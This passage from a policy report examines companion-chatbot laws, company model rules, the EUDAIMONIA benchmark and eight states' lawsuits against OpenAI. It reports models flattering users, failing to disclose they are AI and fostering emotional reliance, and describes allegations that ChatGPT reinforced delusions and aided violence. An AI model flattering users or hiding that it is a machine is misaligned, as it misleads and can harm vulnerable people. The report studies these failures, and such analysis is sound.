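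The response after detection also varies. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text of Adam's Law is looser, requiring the company to either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line when a threat is credible and imminent. Its duty to tell a parent is firmer once it knows that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations.

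### What companies tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution apply to adults as well as children, so they could cover some of the people the laws miss. In October 2025, OpenAI added a rule that its models should support users' ties to other people and avoid fostering isolation or emotional reliance on the model. Neither businesses nor users can switch this rule off, because OpenAI gave it the highest level of authority. Both can change tone and style, which have the lowest level. A business could therefore give companion mode an affectionate voice, but could not have it discourage users from spending evenings with friends.

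Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is similar. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to flatter people or to encourage more engagement or reliance than is good for them. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while helping them find other support. Under the constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. That test is sensible for someone who uses Claude to write code, but hard to apply to someone who sincerely endorses an AI companion that is isolating them.

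Businesses can give Claude another name and personality, but they can't have it manipulate users against their own interests, deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or withhold basic safety information when a life is at risk. Users can also change some defaults, for example by asking Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, as long as they show no signs of being at risk.

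These rules are voluntary, and a company can rewrite them whenever it likes. A model's conduct may also fall short of them.

### How models behave in tests

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests models against its own code of conduct, which overlaps with the companies' rules. Under this code, a chatbot should by default be open about being a machine, protect users' relationships with other people, and not prolong conversations needlessly. An informed adult may override the defaults, for instance by asking for role-play. The paper turns the code into nine requirements that a judge can check in a single reply, such as not claiming to have feelings and not flattering the user.

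The test has 969 opening messages. About a third are real messages that people sent to ChatGPT, and the rest are rewritten versions of real ones. To decide what to check for each message, the researchers collected replies from three older models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4). If any of them broke a requirement, that requirement became a check for that message, which produced 3,147 checks. Each newer model then answered every message once, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies. Using a judge from OpenAI or Google instead hardly changed the ranking.

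A violation rate of 30% therefore means that a model failed 30% of the checks that an older model had failed. The share of ordinary replies that break the code is probably much lower. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that a violation doesn't show that anyone was harmed.

GPT-5.5 had the lowest violation rate, 27.2%, among the 22 models in the results the team published in May 2026. Four models released in September brought the total to 26. Among these, Grok-4.7 violated 13.8% of checks, GPT-6 Astra 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6%. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed at around 60%. Because the September models came out after the messages became public, the researchers also tested with 229 longer conversations that they had kept private. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra still had the lowest rates, though these rose to 20.1% and 24.0%.

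Progress was much slower on some requirements than on others. Across all 26 models, the models failed to disclose that they were AI in 63% of checks where the user seemed to treat the model as a person. Even Grok-4.7 failed 53.1% of these checks. The models also offered comfort or a substitute for human company to someone in distress in 63% of the relevant checks, and flattered the user in 54%.

Only some of these failures would break the companies' own rules. Anthropic forbids Claude to deny being an AI when someone sincerely asks, but under the test, a model also fails if it doesn't volunteer that it is an AI. A comforting reply to a lonely person can count as a violation under the test, though Anthropic allows emotional support. Flattery conflicts most clearly with the rules, because Anthropic's constitution and the researchers' code both discourage it.

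New York's second law bans flattery for anyone who hasn't passed an age check and allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. If recent models still flatter people in about half of the situations chosen to provoke it, a company can't comply just by changing a setting and would probably have to retrain the model or filter its replies.

### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they coordinated the suits and share counsel but filed separately. None of the eight states had a companion law in force. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have passed laws that take effect in 2027, and the other five are not among the 12 states that Tobey and colleagues list. All eight suits rely on general consumer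 protection law, so a company can face legal claims over a default that no chatbot statute mentions.

The suits concern how ChatGPT talks to users by default, as well as missing safeguards. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

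OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards. It named parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections in the model. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter guardrails. These measures address part of the complaint about children. Apart from break reminders, they do little for a lonely adult whose delusion an agreeable model has encouraged.

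### Fixed rules or more evidence?

One argument for uniform mandates is that a company making its companion less engaging may lose users to a rival that doesn't, and a rule that covers every company removes that disadvantage. OpenAI supported Adam's Law, and in its reply to the eight states it asked for policies that apply to the whole industry. Fixed rules are also easy to check, because an inspector can see whether memory is off for a 14-year-old without having to prove how memory affects them. And waiting for the results of long trials leaves people exposed to harm.

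Lawmakers are writing details into law that nobody has properly tested. Both states' new laws restrict memory, but the trial by Kirk and colleagues does not support singling out memory for removal, at least for adults. New York's law switches off 12 features together, so even if teenagers do better afterwards, it will be hard to tell which features mattered.

A mandate can also prevent anyone from discovering that it is wrong. Once New York's law is in force, a company can't randomly give some minors there a chatbot with memory and compare them with minors who don't have it. New York's law starts six months before California's main rules, so researchers may get one natural experiment, comparing teenagers in the two states during those months. The comparison would fail if companies applied New York's rules across the country, which they may well do to save trouble, given how many rules they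 face. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

Broad rules can become bans in practice. In 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom feared that the bill could unintentionally shut minors out altogether. Connecticut has since adopted a similar rule. Almost any capable chatbot can produce a harmful reply under some conditions, so a cautious company may exclude minors entirely, as Character.AI did with open-ended chat.

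Lawmakers could instead require companies to produce the missing evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper on designing language models for well-being, recommends opt-in follow-ups with users days or weeks after a conversation, and repeating the same tests after each model update. Current reporting duties require less. From July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to report how many crisis referrals they made, but that number could rise because more users are in crisis or because detection has improved. Adam's Law is more demanding and requires a risk assessment before release and an independent audit. But the audit checks whether a company followed the rules, so a company could pass it every year without learning whether its young users were better off.
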